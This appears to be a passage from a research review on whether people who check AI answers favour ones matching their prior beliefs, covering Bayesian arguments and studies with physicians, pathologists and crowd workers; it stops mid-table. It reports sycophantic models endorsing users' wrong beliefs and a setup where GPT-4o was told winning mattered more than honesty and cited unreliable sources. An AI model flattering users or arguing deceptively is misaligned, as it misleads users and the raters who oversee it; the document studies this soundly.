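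Agreement is also weaker evidence when the person knows less. If she can only guess, the chance that an answer they agree on is right stays at 80%, the AI's usual accuracy. If a common misconception makes people wrong 70% of the time, that chance falls to 63%, even if her mistakes and the AI's are otherwise unrelated. She should then trust the answer less because it agrees with hers, but people who have a misconception don't know it.

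Pure echoing is an extreme case, but sycophantic models come fairly close. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests of seven model families in which the models endorsed users' stated wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. If an AI endorsed wrong beliefs at that rate and also endorsed every correct one, the person in the example would be right 79% of the time when the AI agreed with them.

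### Counting a belief twice

An AI usually gives reasons as well as an answer, and the evaluator has to decide how strong they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, tells her what to do next:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be if its conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim is true at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and reads a rationale of strength 2. If the rationale supports the claim, her odds should rise to 6 to 1 (86%). If it opposes the claim, they should fall to 1.5 to 1 (60%). She is not biased if she still believes the claim after reading a decent argument against it.

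She becomes biased when she also uses her belief to grade the evidence, because the belief then counts twice, once in her starting odds and again in her scores. Suppose she scores the congruent rationale as 3 and the incongruent one as 1.2, when both should get a 2. She ends at 9 to 1 (90%) if she reads only the congruent rationale and 2.5 to 1 (71%) if she reads only the incongruent one. If she reads both, they should cancel out and leave her at her starting odds of 3 to 1, but she ends at 7.5 to 1 (88%).

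A careful evaluator and a biased one can both accept an answer that fits their prior beliefs and reject one that does not, so an experimenter cannot tell from their verdicts which of them is biased. Even a perfectly rational person can accept more bad rationales when she agrees with the conclusion. To detect bias, the experimenter has to know how strong the evidence was and how much it changed the evaluator's belief.

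### Judging a source by what it tells you

In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) reject the assumption behind the last example, that everyone should give equally good arguments for and against a claim the same rating. Much of what people know comes from others, whose reliability they have to estimate, and often the only clue is whether a report sounds plausible. A surprising report should make the listener believe the claim a little more but also trust the source a little less. People with opposite beliefs will therefore reasonably disagree about which sources to trust.

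Trusting an answer more because it agrees with you can badly mislead individuals. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation by Erik Olsson in which rational agents learned from the world and from one another, and adjusted their trust in each other. Some ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most reached the truth. Hahn and Harris conclude that researchers have shown an interesting bias only if people are wrong on average across many cases and some other procedure would do better. They think most studies of motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach) fail this test.

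Lord and colleagues, who ran the death-penalty study, anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that a reader may reasonably doubt a study because she finds its result implausible. But they objected to her then using that same study to strengthen the belief that made her doubt it.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still become more confident in opposite conclusions. In one example, a patient has one of four diseases. Y1 and Y2 need one kind of treatment, and L1 and L2 need another. A doctor gives Y1 a 40% chance, L2 30%, Y2 25% and L1 5%, so she is 65% confident that the disease is a Y. She then sees two test results, one naming L1 and the other Y1. Each test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. At least one result must be wrong,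 and since she considers Y1 eight times as likely as L1, she mostly dismisses the L1 result. Bayes' rule raises her confidence in a Y disease to 82%. A second doctor, whose probabilities for the Y and L diseases are swapped, sees the same results and becomes 82% confident in an L disease.

The doctors can do this because they have views about individual diseases. If each had thought the two diseases in a class equally likely, the results would have cancelled out and neither doctor's opinion would have changed. The same goes for someone reading an AI's rationale. A person who doubts that hydroxychloroquine works has good reason to give little weight to several hundred recoveries if they know the large trials, but not if they merely feel that the drug doesn't work.

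Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a version of this task. Where Bayes' rule called for more confidence, 43% of participants became more confident after the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right. In a control group, where the results should have cancelled out, 22% did. Without the reminder, though, the most common response was to become less confident (40%), so people followed the rule only loosely. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original data can't rule out the possibility that Lord's participants reasoned like the doctors.

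Doubts about the source justify giving extra weight to an answer you agree with less than they seem to. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the AI knows the answer, and that otherwise it picks a side at random. It then argues for the right side two times in three, so its argument should shift her odds by a factor of 2 toward whichever side it takes. Suppose also that she starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a claim. She should raise her estimate that the AI knows the answer from 33% to 43% if it argues for the claim, and lower it to 20% if it argues against. Hahn and Harris are right that she should revise this estimate, and she should use the new one when the AI answers her next question.

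But she has already learned all she can from this argument. If she rescores it using her new level of trust, she will give it 2.5 when it is congruent and 1.5 when it is incongruent. If she revises her trust and rescores it again, she will give it 3.25 and 1.25, close to the biased evaluator's scores of 3 and 1.2. Each step feels like a reasonable judgement about the source, which may be why people find the mistake hard to notice.

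### Experiments that can tell the difference

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that the usual experiments cannot separate bias from sound inference. Researchers commonly describe the same study with a politically welcome result to some people and an unwelcome one to others, or attribute the same information to a welcome or an unwelcome source. Both designs vary more than whether people want to believe the result, because people usually also had grounds to think an unwelcome result unlikely. Showing one AI rationale to believers and doubters has the same weakness. The rationale's flaws are the same for both groups, but the groups may know different things about the subject.

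One remedy is to measure people's beliefs first and then give them evidence of known strength. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew to be correct two thirds of the time. Seeing "TRUE" should therefore have doubled the odds they gave the statement, moving someone who was 60% confident to 75%. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended closer to the right figure, and there was little evidence that they favoured their own party more than other participants did.

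This result doesn't necessarily contradict the syllogism studies, in which more reflective people showed a larger difference in how they judged welcome and unwelcome conclusions. The experiment tested whether people combine beliefs with evidence correctly. The word "TRUE" contains no reasoning to check, and the researchers had told everyone how reliable it was. Evaluators who read an AI's rationale must first judge how strong it is, and that judgment could be biased even if they then combine it with their beliefs correctly.

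In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. Each answer was a number that the participant thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Participants then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs, and judged whether it was more likely to have come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because they thought "higher" and "lower" were equally probable, neither message gave them any information about the source. Yet they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their political party. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and the result held up when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later.

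No prior belief can justify that difference, because the study gave each person a message she had no reason to trust or doubt. It therefore shows that people favour what they want to be true, but not how they treat claims they believe without wanting them to be true. A freelancer checking an AI's answer about contract law, for example, may have a firm opinion without wanting either side to be right. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists distinguishing motivated reasoning from other causes of bias as an open problem. *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* describes an attempt to do so by manipulating motives such as the wish to fit in.

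Another test is whether a person can predict which way her opinion will move. A standard Bayesian cannot, because her current belief equals the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, calls this the martingale property. The careful evaluator in the earlier example starts at 75% confidence. If the AI argues for the right side two thirds of the time, she has a 58% chance of reading a rationale that agrees with her, which raises her confidence to 86%, and a 42% chance of reading one that disagrees, which lowers it to 60%. Weighted by their chances, these average 75%. The biased evaluator's average is 82%, so even before she reads anything, she can expect to become more confident. Jern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a gambler becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red, no matter which colour comes up.

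Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard assumptions, predictable polarisation is irrational whatever people already believe and whomever they trust. This weakens the defence that people polarise because of their background knowledge. Dorst still thinks people who polarise predictably can be rational, but he gives up the standard assumptions to defend them. Whether confirmation bias is irrational therefore depends partly on an unsettled question about what rationality requires. Researchers studying AI oversight can often avoid that question, because they know which answers are right and can measure whether people's way of judging makes them less accurate.

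### When the AI chooses evidence to fit the belief

A person can reason perfectly and still become overconfident if she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. In Batista and Griffiths's model of this, a rational person sees some initial data, considers several explanations, and tells an AI one of them, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it. A neutral AI gives her examples from the real world regardless of what she told it, and as these accumulate she approaches the truth. A sycophantic AI gives her examples of what she would see if her explanation were correct. She doesn't know this, so she updates as though they came from the real world.

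Write *h* for an explanation, d₀ for the initial data and d₁ for the AI's example. Batista and Griffiths proved that, for a sycophantic AI,

average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

People's average confidence in each explanation doesn't change, so as a group they have learned nothing, but individuals' beliefs do change. Suppose everyone is 60% confident in explanation B and 40% in explanation A, and each example is twice as likely under one explanation as under the other. After one example, the 60% of people who tell the AI "B" rise to 64% confidence in B on average, and the 40% who tell it "A" fall to 54% confidence in B. The overall average is still 60%, but both groups have become surer of what they told the AI, even though nobody in the model tends to favour her own view. With more examples, they become surer still.

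To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people first think of a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One group got sequences chosen to fit their stated rule (for example, 8-10-12), and a second got sequences chosen to break it (2-8-14). A third got random even numbers, and a fourth used the model without special instructions on how to choose sequences.

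| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the AI praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose AI was set up to confirm their guesses, and people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. When the AI confirmed their guesses, participants who never found the rule still gained 10.5 points of confidence on average. They became more confident in a wrong answer although nothing they read was false, since every sequence they saw satisfied the true rule.

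The results for confidence are stronger than for discovery. The difference in discovery rates between the fitting and breaking sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the fitting group (2%), but that can hardly explain a gap of 66 points. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. On questions where people have long-held views, they may be harder to move, or a model's answers may be worded more to avoid offending them.

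A trial under way at University College London uses more realistic questions. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, plan to have 1,000 people discuss President Trump's trade and economic policies with an AI interviewer, then predict whether his approval ratings on those subjects will rise. Some will get help from a chatbot that can read their interview, others from one that cannot, and the rest will get no help. Thaler and Wang will test whether the chatbot's forecasts lean towards what people told the interviewer, and whether people allow for this. Their August 2026 registration contains no results.

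### Why a good reasoner can supply a poor label

Suppose a hundred raters each believe the same false claim at odds of 3 to 1. They compare a response that supports the claim with one that argues against it. The second makes the better case, and together the two arguments should halve each rater's odds. Every rater correctly updates to 1.5 to 1, still thinks the claim is probably true, and so prefers the response that supports it. The developer receives a hundred votes for the false answer, even though every rater judged the case against it to be stronger.

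The developer wanted to know what the raters learned from reading the responses, but the votes mostly reflect a belief the raters already shared. Adding more raters with the same belief won't correct this, because their errors overlap like those of a person and an AI that are both wrong. Asking raters how much better one response is would help a little, since these raters should say "slightly better" where a biased rater might say "much better". Begby's *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* makes a similar point about politics, where people can each reason acceptably and still form groups that serve everyone badly.

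Raters' prior beliefs are often useful. A developer who hires doctors to compare medical answers is paying for what they already know, which improves their labels if it is correct. The danger is greatest when raters share a misconception that the model has also learned, perhaps from the same books and websites. The model's wrong answer then looks right to nearly everyone who checks it, and training on their labels can reinforce the error.

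Preference data also don't record what a rater learns from a response she rates poorly. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated research linking the habit to a disease less favourably than other readers did, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

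## Do people accept wrong AI advice more often when it matches their first judgement?

Researchers usually test this by asking people for an answer, showing them an AI's answer, and letting them answer again. In these experiments, people almost never give up a wrong answer when the AI gives the same one, but they do so more often when the AI gives a different one. It is harder to say why, because even someone who reads carefully has little reason to change her mind when the AI's answer matches her own.

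### Errors that an AI confirms

In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 Swedish physicians to predict which of ten young children would get repeated ear infections, based on seven risk factors such as earlier infections, siblings and parental smoking. Each physician then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their own, then saw how heavily the model weighed each risk factor and could revise again. The model was wrong about four of the children. The physicians didn't know this, and Rosenbacke asked them to assume that the model was validated and met national guidelines. The table shows how they responded to the prediction before seeing the weights.

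| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | First answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong, so it agreed | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong | Right, so it disagreed | 22 of 31 |
| Right | Wrong, so it disagreed | 14 of 20 |
| Right | Right, so it agreed | 35 of 35 |

When the model agreed with the physicians' first answers, they kept all 24 of the wrong ones (false confirmation) and all 35 of the right ones. When it disagreed, they kept 71% of their wrong answers and 70% of their right ones. Their decisions depended on whether the model agreed with them and hardly at all on whether it was right. One physician told Rosenbacke, "I don't change where I'm already correct".

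Rosenbacke attributes about two thirds of the errors in the study to false confirmation, and overstates the damage by counting it as a 26-point loss of accuracy. Some of those errors began as correct answers that physicians abandoned when the model contradicted them. The thesis counts these as false confirmations because the physicians then agreed with the model. The rest were wrong before the model gave any advice, so the physicians would presumably have made them without it. Their overall accuracy rose from 50% alone to 57% after they saw the predictions and weights. An AI that confirms an error does not necessarily leave the patient worse off than having no AI advice, although better advice could have corrected the error. It does add harm if the physician becomes too sure to order another test or ask a colleague.

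Medical ethicists disagree about whether a doctor who uses AI for a second opinion needs a further check when it agrees with her. Kempt and Nagel argued that she needs another human opinion only if the AI's conclusion differs substantially from hers. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs as much scrutiny as disagreement. In *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), Rosenbacke and three colleagues argue that the answer depends on how common false confirmation is, meaning how often the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. In the ear-infection study, 24 of the 59 answers on which physician and model first agreed were wrong (41%). In the skin-lesion study that Wies and colleagues analysed, where the AI was much more accurate, 15% were wrong. A doctor who stopped checking whenever the AI agreed with her would miss all of these errors, though if she were short of time she might still do better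 to spend her effort on the disagreements.

Skill does not seem to help people notice errors that they share with an AI. In Wies and colleagues' study, the 15 most accurate clinicians kept 12 of the 13 wrong diagnoses they shared with the AI, and the 20 least accurate kept 37 of 41. With the AI's help, the most accurate group's wrong diagnoses rose from 26 to 38 out of 205, while the least accurate group's fell from 145 to 99 out of 272. Each clinician had judged only about 14 lesions, so some of the best had probably been lucky and some of the worst unlucky. Both groups would have moved towards the average in a second round even without an AI, so the most accurate group's extra errors do not show that AI advice harms experts.

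The clinicians also rated their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 10. Rosenbacke found that when they and the AI were both wrong, they changed 2.3% of their diagnoses if they trusted the advice highly (above 8) and 50% if they trusted it little (below 4). But clinicians with little trust also abandoned 40.5% of their correct diagnoses when the AI agreed with them, almost as large a share as when both were wrong, perhaps because they were unsure about the lesion itself. The ratings may also partly reflect the decision, since clinicians who ended up disagreeing with the AI would naturally report less trust in its advice.

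Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, asked people directly about AI advice rather than inferring their opinion of it from whether they kept their answer. Mental-health professionals and psychology students read a description of a patient, made a diagnosis, and then saw an assessment and a triage recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own view.

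Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but a competent clinician would behave the same way, because the more she knows, the more she should doubt a recommendation that contradicts her. To show that participants gave too much weight to agreement, a study would have to compare how much they trusted the recommendations with how often the recommendations were correct. It would also have to measure expertise by accuracy, because self-described experts are not always more accurate.

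### Estimates instead of verdicts

When people give a number instead of a diagnosis, researchers can measure whether and how far they move towards the AI's answer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. More than half of the specialists had over 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The specialists judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The AI's estimates were accurate for about half of the images. In each round, the specialists judged half the images against a ten-second timer.

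Rosbach and colleagues looked at estimates that were still more than five points off with the AI's help, and where the specialist and the AI had erred in the same direction. They used a regression to compare how far the specialist's first and final estimates were from the AI's. The slope was 0.61, so a specialist who started ten points further from the AI tended to end about six points further from it. The researchers took this as a sign of confirmation bias, since people ended up closest to the AI when they had started close to it.

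But a specialist with no such bias would produce the same slope. Suppose she always moves a fixed fraction *w* of the way from her own estimate to the AI's:

final estimate = first estimate + w × (AI's estimate − first estimate)

distance left = (1 − w) × starting distance

If *w* is 0.39, the slope is 0.61. A specialist who starts at 30% when the AI's estimate is 40% ends at about 34%, six points from the AI's estimate. One who starts at 20% when the AI's estimate is 60% ends at about 36%, 24 points from it. Both give the AI the same weight, and the second ends further away only because she started further away.

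Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to see whether the weight itself changed. They called the AI's estimate congruent if it was within 15 points of the specialist's first estimate and incongruent otherwise.

| | Congruent (78 estimates) | Incongruent (139 estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the specialist's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
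| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Specialists seem to have relied on the AI more when its estimate was close to their own (the congruent group) than when it was not (the incongruent group). However, the way the researchers selected cases could produce much of this difference. They kept only cases in which the specialist's final estimate was wrong by more than five points. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the AI estimates 42%, and a specialist first estimates 70%. If she adopts the AI's figure, she is nearly right, so the researchers drop her case. If she moves only to 65%, they keep it. The incongruent group therefore lost many of the people who had followed good advice. The congruent group lost none in this way, because the researchers included a case there only if the AI was also wrong by more than five points. A simpler measure, how far specialists moved towards the AI's estimate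 as a fraction of the initial gap, differed much less between the groups (0.55 against 0.49).

Rosbach and colleagues had expected specialists to show more confirmation bias under time pressure, but the slope fell from 0.65 without the timer to 0.56 with it. On the fixed-fraction formula, the weight on the AI rose from 0.35 to 0.44. Across all the images, specialists also moved 0.55 of the way towards the AI with the timer, compared with 0.49 without it. Both results probably reflect the same tendency of hurried people to rely more on the AI. The researchers similarly suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias.

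In the syllogism experiments, hurried people relied more on what they already believed. The pathologists could also use the AI's figure on the screen, which took even less effort than using their own judgement, especially since the image blurred after about seven and a half seconds. So time pressure may increase reliance on prior beliefs when people read an argument without help, and reduce it when an AI provides an answer.

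### Unbiased people can produce the same results

All the studies with known errors left agreement between the AI and the person to chance. Images or patients on which both make the same mistake may be unusual in other ways. *What's the Difference?*, an experiment by Niklas Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, avoided this problem. Each of 81 people read eight short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation with two or three sentences of reasons and answered again. The researchers had written a recommendation for every possible diagnosis, so the software could play one that agreed with the participant in four cases and one that disagreed in the other four.

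| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 4 of 324 (1.2%) | 148 of 324 (45.7%) |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to answer again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The experiment also compared a human-like voice with a robotic one. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but the type of voice had no detectable effect on any of these results.

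The researchers concede that simple deference could explain the first row, because someone who always copies the AI changes her answer only when it disagrees. They base their case for confirmation bias mostly on the second row, where participants' confidence rose by nearly a point after the AI agreed with them but barely fell after it contradicted them. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as she gains after agreement.

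That argument overlooks what the ratings refer to. After a contradiction, many people switch, and they then rate their confidence in a different diagnosis. Suppose two people both believe that the AI is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two wrong diagnoses at random. One is 50% confident in her first choice and the other 80%, and each divides the remainder equally between the other two options. Bayes' rule gives their confidence in whichever diagnosis they now think most likely:

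| | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | 82% | 95% |
| AI disagrees | Switches, 61% | Keeps her choice, 59% |

On average, their confidence rises by 24 points when the AI agrees and falls by 5 when it disagrees, and half of them switch after a disagreement. This is very close to the pattern in the experiment, though neither person is biased.

A better comparison leaves out everyone who switched. Participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost only 0.36 points of confidence on average, far less than people gained from agreement. In the example, the person who keeps her choice loses more from disagreement (21 points) than she would have gained from agreement (15). So people may really respond more strongly to agreement than to disagreement. But those who thought most highly of the AI had probably switched, leaving a group that would have paid it little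 attention anyway.

The difference in response times also has a simple possible explanation. A person whom the AI has contradicted has to choose between two diagnoses, while a person whom it has supported only needs to press the same button again. We therefore can't tell from the extra three seconds whether people were examining the AI's reasons. The study also can't show that people accepted wrong advice, because the researchers never scored the diagnoses as correct or incorrect.

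People can also overvalue an AI's agreement without being biased towards their own view. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Treating the predictions as independent makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is, so someone who does this will be overconfident when the AI agrees with her, even if she has no wish to defend her answer.

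### What asking first does to people

Experiments that compare people's judgements before and after AI advice have to ask for a first judgement, and asking for it may change the behaviour they measure. Kokje, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, varied when people saw an AI's advice on whether two faces matched. When the advice came later, and only on request or when it conflicted with the person's decision, people over-relied on it less but also ignored more of its correct advice. People who have already committed to an answer seem to follow the AI less, whether or not it is right.

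Rosenbacke went further and had the physicians rank the risk factors before they looked at any patient, so that they would think for themselves. He suspects that this helped them resist bad advice but also made them cling to their first answers. In everyday use, many people read the AI's answer before they have formed a view, so they may stick to their own judgement less often than people did in these experiments. The results apply best to workplaces where professionals record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

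The time between the two judgements also matters. Rosenbacke's physicians and Röthlingshöfer's participants were asked again almost at once. The physicians changed none of the answers that matched the AI's, and the participants changed 1.2%. The dermatology clinicians were asked again at least two weeks later, and they changed 7% of their correct diagnoses and 13% of their wrong ones even though the AI agreed. After two weeks, people look at the image afresh and some reach another conclusion. People who are asked again almost at once would need a new thought about the case to change the answer they have just given, and the experiments gave them little to prompt one.

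### A cleaner test

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only C is correct. The researcher randomly shows each participant who chooses A an AI argument for either A or B, and both arguments contain the same kind of flaw. If these participants accept the argument for A more often, the question's difficulty cannot explain the difference, because they all made the same mistake on the same question. The researcher can control for the quality of the arguments by showing the same two to participants who chose B. Another group should answer twice without any AI, to measure how often people correct themselves on a second look.

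No study described so far in this section does all of this. Rosenbacke, Rosbach and Wies knew which answers were wrong, but did not control when the AI agreed with the participant or match the quality of its reasons. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues controlled the agreement and wrote the reasons to a common pattern, but did not score the answers. None had a group that answered twice without AI, though the study of primary-care physicians came closer by hiding some of the AI's suggestions.

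Participants may have had good grounds for choosing A, so the researcher would also need to ask them separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the argument supports it. A careful reader can think a conclusion is true but that the argument doesn't support it. The experiments in this section mostly asked people what they concluded, so they are better evidence of whose answer people adopted than of whose reasoning they accepted.

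### Using agreement to judge the AI

People rarely know how accurate an AI is, so they look for clues, and the easiest one to find is whether it agrees with them. In three randomised experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), people made decisions with a model's help. When participants had no information about the model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

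Testing an adviser by whether it agrees with one's confident answers is sensible if those answers are usually right. An evaluator who knows contract law well can learn something useful about an AI by asking it a few questions in that area. But if she is confidently wrong, she will trust an AI that shares her misconception and distrust one that corrects it. She may then carry that trust over to other subjects and accept the AI's errors there, whether or not they match what she believed. An experiment that looks at one answer at a time would not detect that her prior belief led her to accept those errors.

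Stereotypes can affect whether people accept advice, much as first judgements can. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants did follow such advice more, and to about the same extent whether it came from AI or a human expert, so the effect was not specific to AI.

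The third experiment repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. This null result deserves weight because it comes from the largest sample and from the people who would actually receive such advice. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways. None of the experiments found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

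Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's Only Fair When I Think It's Fair*, found that how fair people thought an AI was, and how much they relied on it, depended on whether its gender bias matched their own. People tended to override recommendations from an AI whose bias differed from theirs, even if the AI was fair by a formal standard. An evaluator checking an AI for bias may therefore approve it because it shares her own bias.

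### What the displayed reasons add

The experiments so far mostly concern an AI's answer rather than its explanation. In Rosenbacke's study, explanations mainly made physicians follow the model more, although in principle they should help people catch mistakes by giving them something to check. After seeing how the model weighed the risk factors, physicians corrected nine more of their errors where it was right and gave up four more correct answers where it was wrong. By then, 30 of their answers matched an error by the model, and the explanation led them to change only one.

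The physicians' comments while thinking aloud fit selective scrutiny. When the model contradicted them, they went through the child's risk factors and compared the model's weights with their own. One considered breastfeeding, heredity, vaccination and a sibling in daycare before deciding to keep their original judgement. When the model agreed with them, only one of the 11 physicians went back to look for a mistake. This evidence is limited because the explanation was a chart of average weights across all the children. Physicians could use it to see that they had ranked the risk factors differently from the model, but it gave them little help in finding out why the model was wrong about a particular child.

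In the dermatology study, explaining individual diagnoses made little difference to how often clinicians rejected good advice. Wies and colleagues report that clinicians who were wrong at first rejected the AI's correct diagnosis in 170 of 359 cases without an explanation and 160 with one.

Experts and novices seem to use explanations differently. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which experienced primary-care physicians resisted an AI's mistakes better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, says that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". If that is right, an expert's prior beliefs help her catch an AI's mistake when it contradicts something she knows,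 but not when she already believes the same mistake, because she would be checking the explanation against that belief.

Explanations can also cause disagreement that the answer alone would not have caused. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judged whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later. An AI model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep the rating or change it. At three job centres, counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. At three others, they also saw the six factors that had most influenced the model.

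The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from their behaviour at the centres without explanations, rather than asking them. Counsellors there tended to lower the model's risk rating for people with a college education, but the model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. So when the model rated someone as high risk and the explanation listed college education as a reason, the counsellor saw a reason that contradicted her own view.

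Wan and colleagues later checked what had happened to the candidates to find out which judgements were wrong. Among 5,728 high-risk ratings, accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points lower with explanations that did not mention college education, and a further 10 points lower with explanations that did. Most of the further loss came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. The regression implies that overriding the model for these college-educated candidates lowered accuracy by about 16 points in centres without explanations and 28 points in centres with them.

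This is one of the few results from real work with known outcomes, and it suggests that people can reject a correct answer because they disagree with a reason given for it. Wan and colleagues think the disputed factor distracted counsellors from the other relevant factors. Seeing college education in the explanation made counsellors less confident when they overrode the model and more confident when they kept its rating. If they had simply been defending their belief, one might expect them to have been more confident when they overrode the model.

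The study has weaknesses. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, with only three centres in each group, and the centres may have differed in how they treated graduates. The researchers also assumed that all the counsellors shared one belief, which some may not have held. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so many of the job seekers were looking for work during the pandemic, when being a graduate may have helped less than usual. Relying on that belief might have led the counsellors to better decisions in a normal year.

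Explanations helped more in the study by González and colleagues. Highlighting the words that had most influenced a very poor model led crowd workers to predict the model's answers instead of the correct ones. But the result depended on both the model and the kind of highlighting.

González and colleagues also tested a much better model on passages with an added sentence designed to mislead a machine but not a person. They compared two ways of calculating which words had mattered most to the model. When the highlighting used integrated gradients, workers predicted the model's answer 52% of the time and gave the correct answer 35% of the time. Highlighting based on plain gradients, a simpler method, helped workers find the correct answer more than it helped them understand the model. They gave the correct answer 60% of the time and predicted the model's answer 49% of the time, which was not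 a significant improvement on having no explanation.

The better model was usually right on ordinary passages, so workers could predict its answers well just by answering the questions themselves. In that setting, integrated gradients seemed to be the better explanation (84% against 79%). With the poor model, where workers' own knowledge didn't help, plain gradients did better (69% against 58%). A developer who tested explanations only on an accurate model would have chosen the method that helped people less when the model was wrong.

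## What happens when judges with strong beliefs weigh AI arguments?

Most experiments on AI advice give people an answer with little supporting argument, on questions that few of them care about. Rahman and colleagues studied judges who had firm views on COVID-19 and could question the AI about its reasons. The AI could cite sources, but the judges couldn't read them, so they had to decide from its arguments and what they already believed.

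The researchers used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that talking can release droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. For each claim, a judge answered true or false, rated her confidence, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and answered again. Each claim took about 11 minutes. In the consultancy sessions, the researchers chose the AI's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. They told it that winning mattered more than honesty and gave it both reliable and unreliable web pages to cite.

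### Arguments from one side

Over 448 consultancy sessions, judges' accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. They would have done slightly better by ignoring the AI, although believing it every time would have reduced their accuracy to 49%. The overall change was small because improvements and errors nearly cancelled out. The published percentages imply that judges went from wrong to right in 79 sessions and from right to wrong in 85.

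The table converts the study's accuracy figures into the share of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant. For example, when the consultant argued for a judge's incorrect first answer, 18.9% of judges ended up right, so the other 81.1% ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| | Consultant argued for the judge's first answer | Consultant argued against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
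| Consultant right | 121 of 135 (89.6%) | 62 of 83 (74.7%) | 14.9 points |
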